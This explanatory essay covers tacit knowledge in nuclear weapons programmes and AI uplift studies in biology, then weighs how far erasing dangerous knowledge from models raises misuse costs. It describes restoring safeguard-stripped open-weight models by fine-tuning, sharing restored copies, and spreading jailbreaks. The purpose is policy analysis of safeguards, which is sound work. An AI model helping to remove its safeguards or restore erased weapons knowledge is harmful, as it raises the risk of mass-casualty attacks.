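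### A laboratory planned for 43 people

The physicists who founded Los Alamos expected an easy job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be simple once someone had produced the nuclear material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

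The basic idea of the bomb and much of the physics were already known when the laboratory opened in 1943. The founders had underestimated the engineering, such as working with unfamiliar metals and making parts to unusual precision.

This shows that a physicist's knowledge was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the missing part was tacit. Knowledge missing from physics textbooks may be written down in a book on metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possibility. They think the historical record suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit, but their conclusion is tentative because few historians had asked the question. The laboratory also grew for other reasons, including a decision to purify plutonium there.

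### Judgement that would not go into a textbook

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. If explicit knowledge were enough anywhere, it should have been enough there. By the late 1980s, designers had the results of decades of nuclear tests, as well as computer models with up to a million lines of code that ran on some of the world's fastest machines.

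The designers said they still needed judgement because even the best models left out important physics. One interviewee thought the models explained 95% of what happened at best and sometimes only 50%. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured energy of an explosion came within 25% of it. Designers therefore had to learn when to trust a model, which they did from tests and older colleagues. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Interviewees estimated that the United States had between 50 and 70 good designers.

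Production depended on judgement too. Parts often arrived with small nicks and scratches, and the factories asked the laboratories which ones mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

The interviewees had an interest in describing their work this way. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that designers can learn their craft only through tests supports that position. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have gained by saying that their models were enough. A more serious limitation is that nearly all these designers had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Larger, simpler designs tolerate more error, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what a country would need for its first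 bomb.

### Copying with the plans in hand

The later nuclear states are a closer test of the argument, because some of them began with another country's design. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of an American bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it. Officials questioned why the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, wanted as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that the description had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

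More than 20 members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. But each had seen only part of the American project, and even when they knew what a finished component looked like, they still had to learn how to make it. In 1944 British planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for all atomic work. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

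The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected allow a rough comparison:

| Country | Help from an earlier weapons programme | Work began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of a bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | People from Los Alamos and a manual | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No known design, and nobody who had designed a bomb | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
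| China | Some data left behind by Soviet advisers | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |

No other country built a bomb faster than the United States, which had started with nothing. The times also don't match the amount of help each country had, since France, with no design to copy, took as long as Britain. One explanation is that having documents and part of a team saves little work. Another is that each country also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, which may have set the pace regardless of what its designers knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from these cases how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency.

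Other evidence is mixed on whether building a weapon depends heavily on experience. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a design that had already worked, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it. One official remarked that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". But the first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the work requires experience that the newcomers lacked. The failures happened at Livermore, the second American laboratory, even though its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's documents. Its first test, in 1953, was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, however, so its failure is weak evidence about the difficulty of copying an existing design.

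Britain's copy also became a different weapon, partly because its designers didn't want an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb on board. They made that change for safety, not because they couldn't reproduce the original.

The hydrogen bomb fits the argument less well. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France, with eight, was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step. Newcomers can apparently pick up some parts of a technology quickly even when they must relearn others slowly.

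### Knowing that it can be done

People would still know that the weapons are possible after any pause in weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider this an important qualification of their thesis, because knowing that something can be done gives people a reason to keep trying, as it did for the Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire.

Governments have behaved in much the same way. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project before August 1945, but made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima. The British test of 1952 weakened a belief in France that only a superpower could build such a weapon, and the Chinese test of 1964 showed poorer countries that they might not need to be highly industrialised to build one. Doubts about whether early designs could work helped delay the American hydrogen bomb, whereas later countries knew that one was possible.

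A previous success can also narrow the search. Suppose there are five plausible ways to make something, each takes a year to try, and only one works. Trying them in random order takes three years on average, while someone who knows which one worked needs only one year. The Manhattan Project pursued several approaches at once. Because the American government published much of the outline in 1945, the Soviet team could concentrate on fewer.

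A filter that removes every technical paper on a process may miss a sentence in an ordinary history that identifies which approach succeeded. That sentence could save a user more time than many of the deleted details.

MacKenzie and Spinardi add two qualifications. Engineers can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional military work. South Africa, for instance, gained technical competence from foreign cooperation on nuclear power. A government or group that accepted a crude weapon might also avoid much of the work that the known programmes did. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building one would be fairly easy for anyone who had the nuclear material, but he later put his name to a more cautious analysis that stressed the range of skills required. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi leave the question open.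 They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which might slow a country's rearmament enough for others to notice it.

### Designers who have never seen a test

Uninvention could also happen by accident in a country that keeps its weapons. The United States stopped testing between 1958 and 1961, and some senior staff left the laboratories near the end of the pause. Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that those who remained, especially the young, began to believe their computer models completely. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. At a meeting of 22 current and retired Los Alamos leaders in 1993, a year after the last American test, one predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on very little data.

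The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which gave the laboratories new experimental facilities and better simulations. Ritchie (2023) explains in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that the program was also meant to keep designers' skills from declining. Critics doubted that it could replace what people had learned from testing.

Ritchie summarises a different account of this period by Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, and his colleague Christopher Henke, who describe stewardship as repair. In their view, knowledge of weapons is something people constantly maintain and revise, not a fixed stock that can only shrink. When testing ended, the laboratories changed how they produced this knowledge, relying more on modelling and simulation. If Sims and Henke are right, a different kind of judgement may replace the kind that is lost when the old designers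 die. But the new kind is hard to check, because the best check would be a nuclear test.

The skill of running a test has fared worse. Since 1993 American policy has required the laboratories to be able to carry out an underground test within two to three years of an order. They held exercises and kept a list of retired staff to call back, but a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, cited by Ritchie, concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed long ago, and much of the equipment was no longer in use. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought that testing would have to be "reinvented".

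### The material the United States forgot how to make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more of the material to refurbish them, it found that it no longer knew how to make it. Fox News quotes government auditors as saying that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left.

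According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late, and the weapons agency spent $69 million on the production problems. That is about 3% of the $2.1 billion the agency estimated it had spent refurbishing warheads and bombs between 2003 and 2008.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit of this apparent small uninvention shows terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. GAO's findings give that argument considerable support. The agency had recognised in advance that it lacked the knowledge, experts and facilities, and had made a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider another material as a fallback. But it failed to use the pilot plant as planned, and the new plant opened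 about a year late, partly because of an unrealistic schedule and disagreements over safety rules. That year is about as long as the whole delay.

Both explanations can be true. Lost knowledge made the job risky, and poor management of that risk caused the delay. The recovery might have cost less with better management, but the agency would still have had to relearn the process.

The agency did learn to make Fogbank again. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it said that other weapons sites and private companies had helped it solve all the problems, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* sums up Los Alamos's article on the episode, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", as a lesson about the importance of an impurity. If the original workers had not realised that an impurity mattered,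 even records they thought complete might have left it out, just as the early laser builders left out things they thought insignificant.

Nuclear Watch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, says recovering Fogbank took only some attention to the problem. It also points out that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building new warheads. Those people had a reason to make the recovery look harder than it was, while Nuclear Watch had a reason to make it look easier.

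### A machine that many countries could build

All these cases concern the bomb itself. A country also needs nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi considered control over that material the key part of existing policy. Gas centrifuges, which separate one form of uranium from another, are one way to produce it. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold.

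MIT's *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts* reports that Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp concludes that the history of centrifuges in 20 countries supports the view that technology is no longer much of a barrier. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he calls it "misguided" to believe that all but a few advanced countries depend on imported equipment. Better design and manufacturing tools, and greater access to information, have made centrifuges easier to build.

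MacKenzie and Spinardi found that newcomers have to repeat much of the original work, and Kemp found that many of them can. Kemp's finding doesn't refute the uninvention thesis, but it makes uninvention much less reassuring. If a country's ordinary engineers have most of the skills needed to build a centrifuge, those skills will survive even if every centrifuge builder retires.

Iraq's experience suggests otherwise. Its nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s, was well funded and bought much specialised equipment from Western companies. Yet by 1991 it had not finished a weapon design or managed to separate uranium on the necessary scale, and MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness. However, Iraq didn't rely only on centrifuges, and an Israeli air raid in 1981 had ended its first plan for obtaining material. One unsuccessful programme also does not contradict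 Kemp's claim about what nearly all states could achieve.

Kemp's evidence has limits too. It covers only countries that tried, so it leaves out any government that judged the task too hard. It also covers only states, which can pay a team for years. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely admiring response, Jenkins notes that experts have argued since 1945 about whether to restrict the technology or reduce the desire for weapons, and doubts that one article will settle the debate.

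### Between a pause and a loss

Ritchie treats the permanence of disarmament as a matter of degree. A country can take its warheads apart but keep the components, factories and staff. It can go further and give up the means of production too, and at the extreme it might give up civilian nuclear power. None of these steps guarantees that the weapons will never return, since a state determined to rebuild them, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. Casper and colleagues made a similar point about the safeguards in AI models.

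Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but everything needed to make it still exists, so they can start again fairly easily. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the experts have died or dispersed, and the connections between what remains have broken. Fogbank had moved a long way towards strong decline, but the agency could still draw on a large weapons industry.

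A case's place on this scale depends partly on whether people with experience are still available. They can supply details that nobody thought to write down, though the British mission shows that a few of them may not know everything the task requires. Records help with what the original makers knew was important. General industry matters at least as much. The Soviet team had a description of the bomb but first had to create an atomic industry and train people to run it, whereas the centrifuge builders in Kemp's argument could start from ordinary engineering.

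It also matters whether the builders need the exact original or anything that works. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2017 that a simple nuclear test would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, a fully instrumented one 24 to 36 months, and a test for developing a new capability 60 months. GAO reports that during the refurbishment of another American weapon, the B61 bomb, tests ruled out reusing one of its old materials. The agency refurbishing the bomb tried to develop a substitute, overspent by $11 million and failed. The old material became acceptable again when some of the refurbishment's objectives changed.

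By all these measures, removing a published procedure from a model erodes the capability very little. The experts, the papers and the industry remain, and retraining a model is far quicker than training a new weapons designer.

How researchers should test erasure also depends on whether they are concerned about recovery of the exact original method or discovery of any method that works. A model could fail every WMDP question about an erased method and still help a user find another that works. However, the failed substitute for the B61 suggests that finding another method can be harder than recovering the first.

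## Whether AI supplies the missing practical skill

The people who tried to copy lasers and bombs had documents and sometimes help from an experienced visitor. A novice today can also describe a failed experiment to an AI model, send it a photograph and ask what went wrong. If the answers are as good as an expert's, the history of weapons programmes may be a poor guide to what a novice can now do.

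Answering questions about practical work is easier than guiding a person through it, which is easier than doing it. Models now answer such questions better than most experts. There is much less evidence that their answers enable a novice to complete the work, and less still that models can do the physical work themselves.

### Better answers than the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with several statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model of the time did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

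Experts average 22.1% on this test. Anthropic reports that two of its closed models scored higher, with 57.4% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 59% for Opus 5 in July. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that did about as well as the experts on the questions without images.

Models have done worse when they had to write out a solution. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. But on 108 questions about repairing a faulty laboratory procedure, which the models had to answer in their own words, they all scored below 42%, the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. Those were the models of August 2025, and current ones may do better.

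A novice also has to get the right answer out of the model. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

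### Plans on paper

Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview moved from answering questions to planning a whole procedure. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Ten biologists using an older model, Opus 4.6, made 6.6 critical mistakes on average. Twelve using Mythos Preview made 4.3, significantly fewer than a group of six who had only the internet. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five plans it wrote without a biologist, so the biologists apparently added little.

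The newer model cut the average number of critical mistakes by a third, but even the best plan contained two, so none of the plans would have worked. The improvement could still matter to someone who goes on to find and correct the remaining mistakes. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be very hard to carry out, because experts also find the procedure difficult.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a biologist's unworkable idea instead of objecting to it.

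### Novices at the bench

Very few studies have let novices try the work in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who could use ChatGPT o1 finished it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

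*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they worked with was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

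The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, one of which was growing cells.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three central tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main result, although biology experts and forecasters with strong track records had expected it to more than double the success rate. AI users did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner, but among all participants the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

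So few people finished that the main result is not very informative. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They therefore added an analysis after the trial that combined the results of all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence that 2025 models did not triple a novice's chances, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

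### Why good answers led to so few finished experiments

Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain and Hong and colleagues almost none, although both groups of novices used models from the same period. A better model therefore can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be simple multiplication:

chance of success = chance of a correct plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 50% to 90%, but the chance of carrying out a correct plan stays at 10%. A written test would show a large improvement. In the lab, success would rise only from 5% to 9%, or from about four people to seven in a group of 77. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

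Test questions are also easier than real troubleshooting because an expert has already noticed what matters about the failed experiment and described it in the right technical terms. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could give that description to a model. At the bench, a novice has to notice that something is wrong before asking about it, and may not know which details to mention. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also fail to recognise wrong answers and don't know what to ask next.

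The form of the advice probably mattered too. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a dish without contaminating it. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users lost some confidence in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

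Participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten AI users never uploaded an image, and participants had only a four-hour introduction, so better training might have helped. More use alone probably would not have, since people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

Some failures came from the models' errors in explicit knowledge and reasoning rather than a lack of manual skill. When participants had to choose and join pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models improve fastest in knowledge and reasoning, so the trial may understate what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case.

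The comparison also gives a rough upper limit on how much erasing biology from the models could have hindered these novices. Both groups had the internet, so erasure could have removed only the help the models added beyond it, which was by the best estimate a factor of 1.4 on a typical task. The limit would be higher for newer models if they add more.

### Have people overstated the barrier?

In a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that making biological weapons depends on knowledge that people can gain only through practice. They argue that both people and AI models can put much of the necessary skill into words, and they cite scientists' past efforts to document virus production step by step. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly expects models to replace some knowledge that used to require decades of experience, and so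 to lower "informational barriers" for inexperienced people.

Historians and sociologists of weapons programmes have reason to doubt that AI supplies the missing practical skill. One reason is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply that new tools demand new expertise. Another is that written procedures often leave out things their writers did without noticing. A model trained on these documents would have the same gaps, unless its training data also included complaints from people who had tried to follow the procedures.

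Part of the disagreement is about which knowledge is missing. A model is well suited to passing on what Collins calls relational knowledge, which one person could tell another but hasn't. Words are less useful for teaching physical skill, and Brent and McKelvey's argument is weakest where a person has to judge by sight or touch.

Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for novices in the laboratory trial, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people overstate the barrier, at least for one common technique. It does not show that AI removed the barrier, since people without AI also succeeded. The very low completion rate for the full sequence supports the historians, who expect difficulty when someone has to combine many steps.

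The evidence may stay thin for a while. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports from a workshop that tests are falling behind AI models' abilities, and that tacit knowledge is one reason rigorous testing in biology is difficult. A good trial also takes months to plan and run, so the models its participants use are outdated by the time it ends.

### Replacing a rare expert

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how strongly to protect a model against misuse in chemistry and biology. A model reaches one of them, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether its recent models can do this, and treats them as if they can.

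A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. With such a model, a well-funded team could complete a project, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The history of weapons programmes raises the similar question of whether a model can replace the experienced visitor.

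Until this summer, a model reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" teams that already included experts to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes. In April, Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help in a literal sense, because they make people more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording to match what it had meant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes made by August. The new threshold is clearer but also harder to meet.

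Anthropic concluded in July that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2. It ran automated tests but no human trials, because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on those tests, however, so Anthropic relied partly on a longer experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In two attempts, Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and then none, because it got stuck checking its own work.

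Three runs are little evidence, although a model that gets lost in a day-long project clearly cannot yet replace an expert who can manage one. The comparison is also weak because the finding for Opus 5 rests partly on an uncertain finding about Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

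Anthropic has since placed three newer models below CB-2. Its most detailed evidence is for Mythos 5.1, released in September. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to use Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. With the model's help, general biologists came close to replacing specialists in a written exercise.

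Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could not replace a world-leading expert. The model rarely had new ideas, accepted the user's framing of a problem, presented guesses as firm figures, and sometimes misreported a scientific paper's findings. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others tended to carry them forward, a difficulty Hong and colleagues also suspected among their novices.

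These judgements rely a lot on opinion. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the finding depends heavily on tests that people have to run.

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, also from September, shared several of the same weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two more planning exercises, which tested Mythos 5.2, released in November. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2,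 but he asks what result would have put it above and doubts that such exercises would reveal a decisive improvement in advance.

These exercises show that a model can save an educated person weeks of reading and planning, but none of them involved hands-on laboratory work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warned that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. That may be right, but the only large trial with novices in a laboratory used models more than a year older than Fable 5.

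### An adviser without hands

Even if AI models come to match the best human advisers, the history of weapons programmes will be an uncertain guide to their effects. An experienced weapons designer takes years to train, can work in only one place at a time and eventually retires. A model's weights can be copied in minutes, and each copy has everything the original learned, so that knowledge isn't lost through retirement. A small group with such a model would no longer have to find a willing expert and persuade them to move.

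Copies can also try many approaches at once. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 64% of the time. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent. Mythos 5.1 tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it, and each of the five plans that Mythos Preview wrote alone contained three to five critical mistakes. If the same hidden mistake ruins every attempt, 20 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Someone also has to find out which attempt worked, which is much slower in biology than in computer security.

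Models are trained on a great deal of text about laboratory work but have almost no experience of doing it. When Romero-Severson and colleagues were preparing their pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away after a switch to o1, but it shows that a model can have general information about a type of machine and still get the details of a particular one wrong. Human experts adjust to an unfamiliar laboratory by looking around and trying things.

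Robots may supply some of the missing practical skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from an industry body, describes AI tools as parts of increasingly automated biological work, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics tests. A robot can log every small adjustment it makes, and another robot of the same type can repeat it, so a skill that used to pass from person to person could be copied as a file.

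A robot could supply the missing practical skill only for conditions that a person or sensor had recorded. For example, nobody programming a robot to measure sapphire in 1999 would have thought to specify grease from behind a particular physicist's ear. Robots also cost money and need maintenance, so they suit laboratories that repeat the same work better than a novice attempting something once.

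A person can also pay an outside company to do a step they can't do themselves, and a model can help them describe what they want. The person then needs less practical skill, but someone at the company sees the order and can refuse it.

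## What a safeguard is worth if it only raises the cost

The fifth premise of the argument from competence is that the people whom the safeguard should stop have enough resources to rebuild an erased capability. Testing a model alone can't show whether this is true, because it also depends on who those people are and what resources they have.

### Whom a higher cost stops

Let c₀ be the cost of getting a harmful result with an intact model, and c₁ the cost after the developer has erased the relevant knowledge. Both include money, time and the effort of learning, as though one scale could measure all three. Someone with means m succeeds with the intact model if m is at least c₀, and with the erased model if m is at least c₁. Erasure therefore stops only the people for whom

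c₀ ≤ m < c₁

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 people who want to cause harm, 700 can't afford c₀, 200 can afford c₀ but not c₁, and 100 can afford c₁.

| Means | People | Intact model | Erased model | Erased model, once someone shares a restored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than c₀ | 700 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| At least c₀, less than c₁ | 200 | Succeed | Fail | Succeed |
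| At least c₁ | 100 | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed |

As long as nobody shares a restored copy, erasure stops 200 of the 300 people who could otherwise have succeeded. That would be a good result, even though anyone with enough money can still defeat the safeguard.

The value of a safeguard that only raises the cost of a capability depends on how many people could afford the capability without the safeguard but can't afford it with one. Making a capability 100 times as expensive achieves nothing if everyone who wants it either couldn't afford it before or can still afford it now. Experiments on tamper resistance measure part of c₁, the cost with the safeguard, but the number of people priced out is much harder to estimate because people who plan attacks can't be reliably surveyed.

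The people erasure stops may also be the less dangerous ones. If each of the 100 with the greatest means would do ten times as much harm as each of the other 200, erasure would stop two-thirds of the people but prevent only a sixth of the harm.

Someone who needs an erased fact can retrain the model, find the fact in a paper, have the model work it out, or use another model that still has it. The cheapest of these routes determines c₁. If retraining costs $5,000 and finding the paper at a library costs $20, making retraining harder doesn't change c₁.

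If a comparable model still has the knowledge, c₁ is hardly higher than c₀. Some developers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. It rates Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Limited", partly because the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

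This is reasonable for a single release, but every developer can use it as an excuse to leave the knowledge in. Removing it from one model achieves little while competitors keep it in theirs, and if every developer reasons this way, nobody removes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in total risk over successive releases.

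### One restored copy

With an open-weight model, the cost c₁ may arise only once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to teams with resources comparable to the developer's. They point out that attackers in the lower tiers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and publish the result for them to download.

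In the invented example, suppose each of the 100 people who can afford c₁ has only a 2% chance of restoring the model and publishing the copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The person who publishes the restored copy could be a hobbyist who dislikes restrictions and has no wish to hurt anyone. If that copy is as easy to get and use as the intact model would have been, erasure stops none of the 300.

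In practice, people who want to use a restored copy still face some obstacles. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues accept that this concentrates the risk from the largest models among well-resourced attackers, though a user can also rent computers. Hosting sites can delete a restored copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual users, but determined users can still find it if someone has uploaded it elsewhere. The copy also provides only what text can convey, so it doesn't supply missing laboratory skill.

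The developer can't recall an open-weight model. If someone discovers a year after release a cheaper way to restore the knowledge, c₁ falls for every copy people have already downloaded.

### Access that a company can withdraw

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface. Users can then restore erased knowledge by training only if the developer offers fine-tuning. The developer can monitor how customers use fine-tuning and close the account of anyone who misuses the model.

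Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards, can spread just as a restored copy can. Anthropic therefore rates a jailbreak's severity partly by how easily an attacker could obtain it and how many tasks it works on. But once the company learns of a jailbreak, it can try to block it for everyone at once. A shared jailbreak may make misuse easier for a few days, whereas a restored open-weight model makes it easier permanently.

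A closed model loses this advantage if someone steals its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warns that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Human skill spreads much more slowly than either. Suppose that learning a skill costs s for each group, restoring a model costs r once, and getting and running a copy costs d. For k groups, the totals are:

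learning the skill: k × s

sharing a restored model: r + k × d

With invented values of 100 for s, 1,000 for r and 1 for d, the total for 50 groups is 5,000 if each learns the skill but only 1,050 if they share the model. The laser builders of the 1970s had to learn much of the technique anew in each laboratory, even with help. The history of weapons programmes therefore makes erasure look more durable than it is for open-weight models, where one success can serve everybody. That history is a better guide to the parts of a task that still require practised manual skill.

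### Arguing that a model can't do it

A developer that wants to release a model may have to explain why the release is safe. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear power, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). In a control argument, the developer claims that the model can't do it with the existing safeguards in place.

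The argument that safeguards will keep a model under control is weak for open-weight models, because users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights. If the model is also competent enough to be dangerous, erasing the dangerous capability is one of the few ways left to argue that the model is unable to cause harm.

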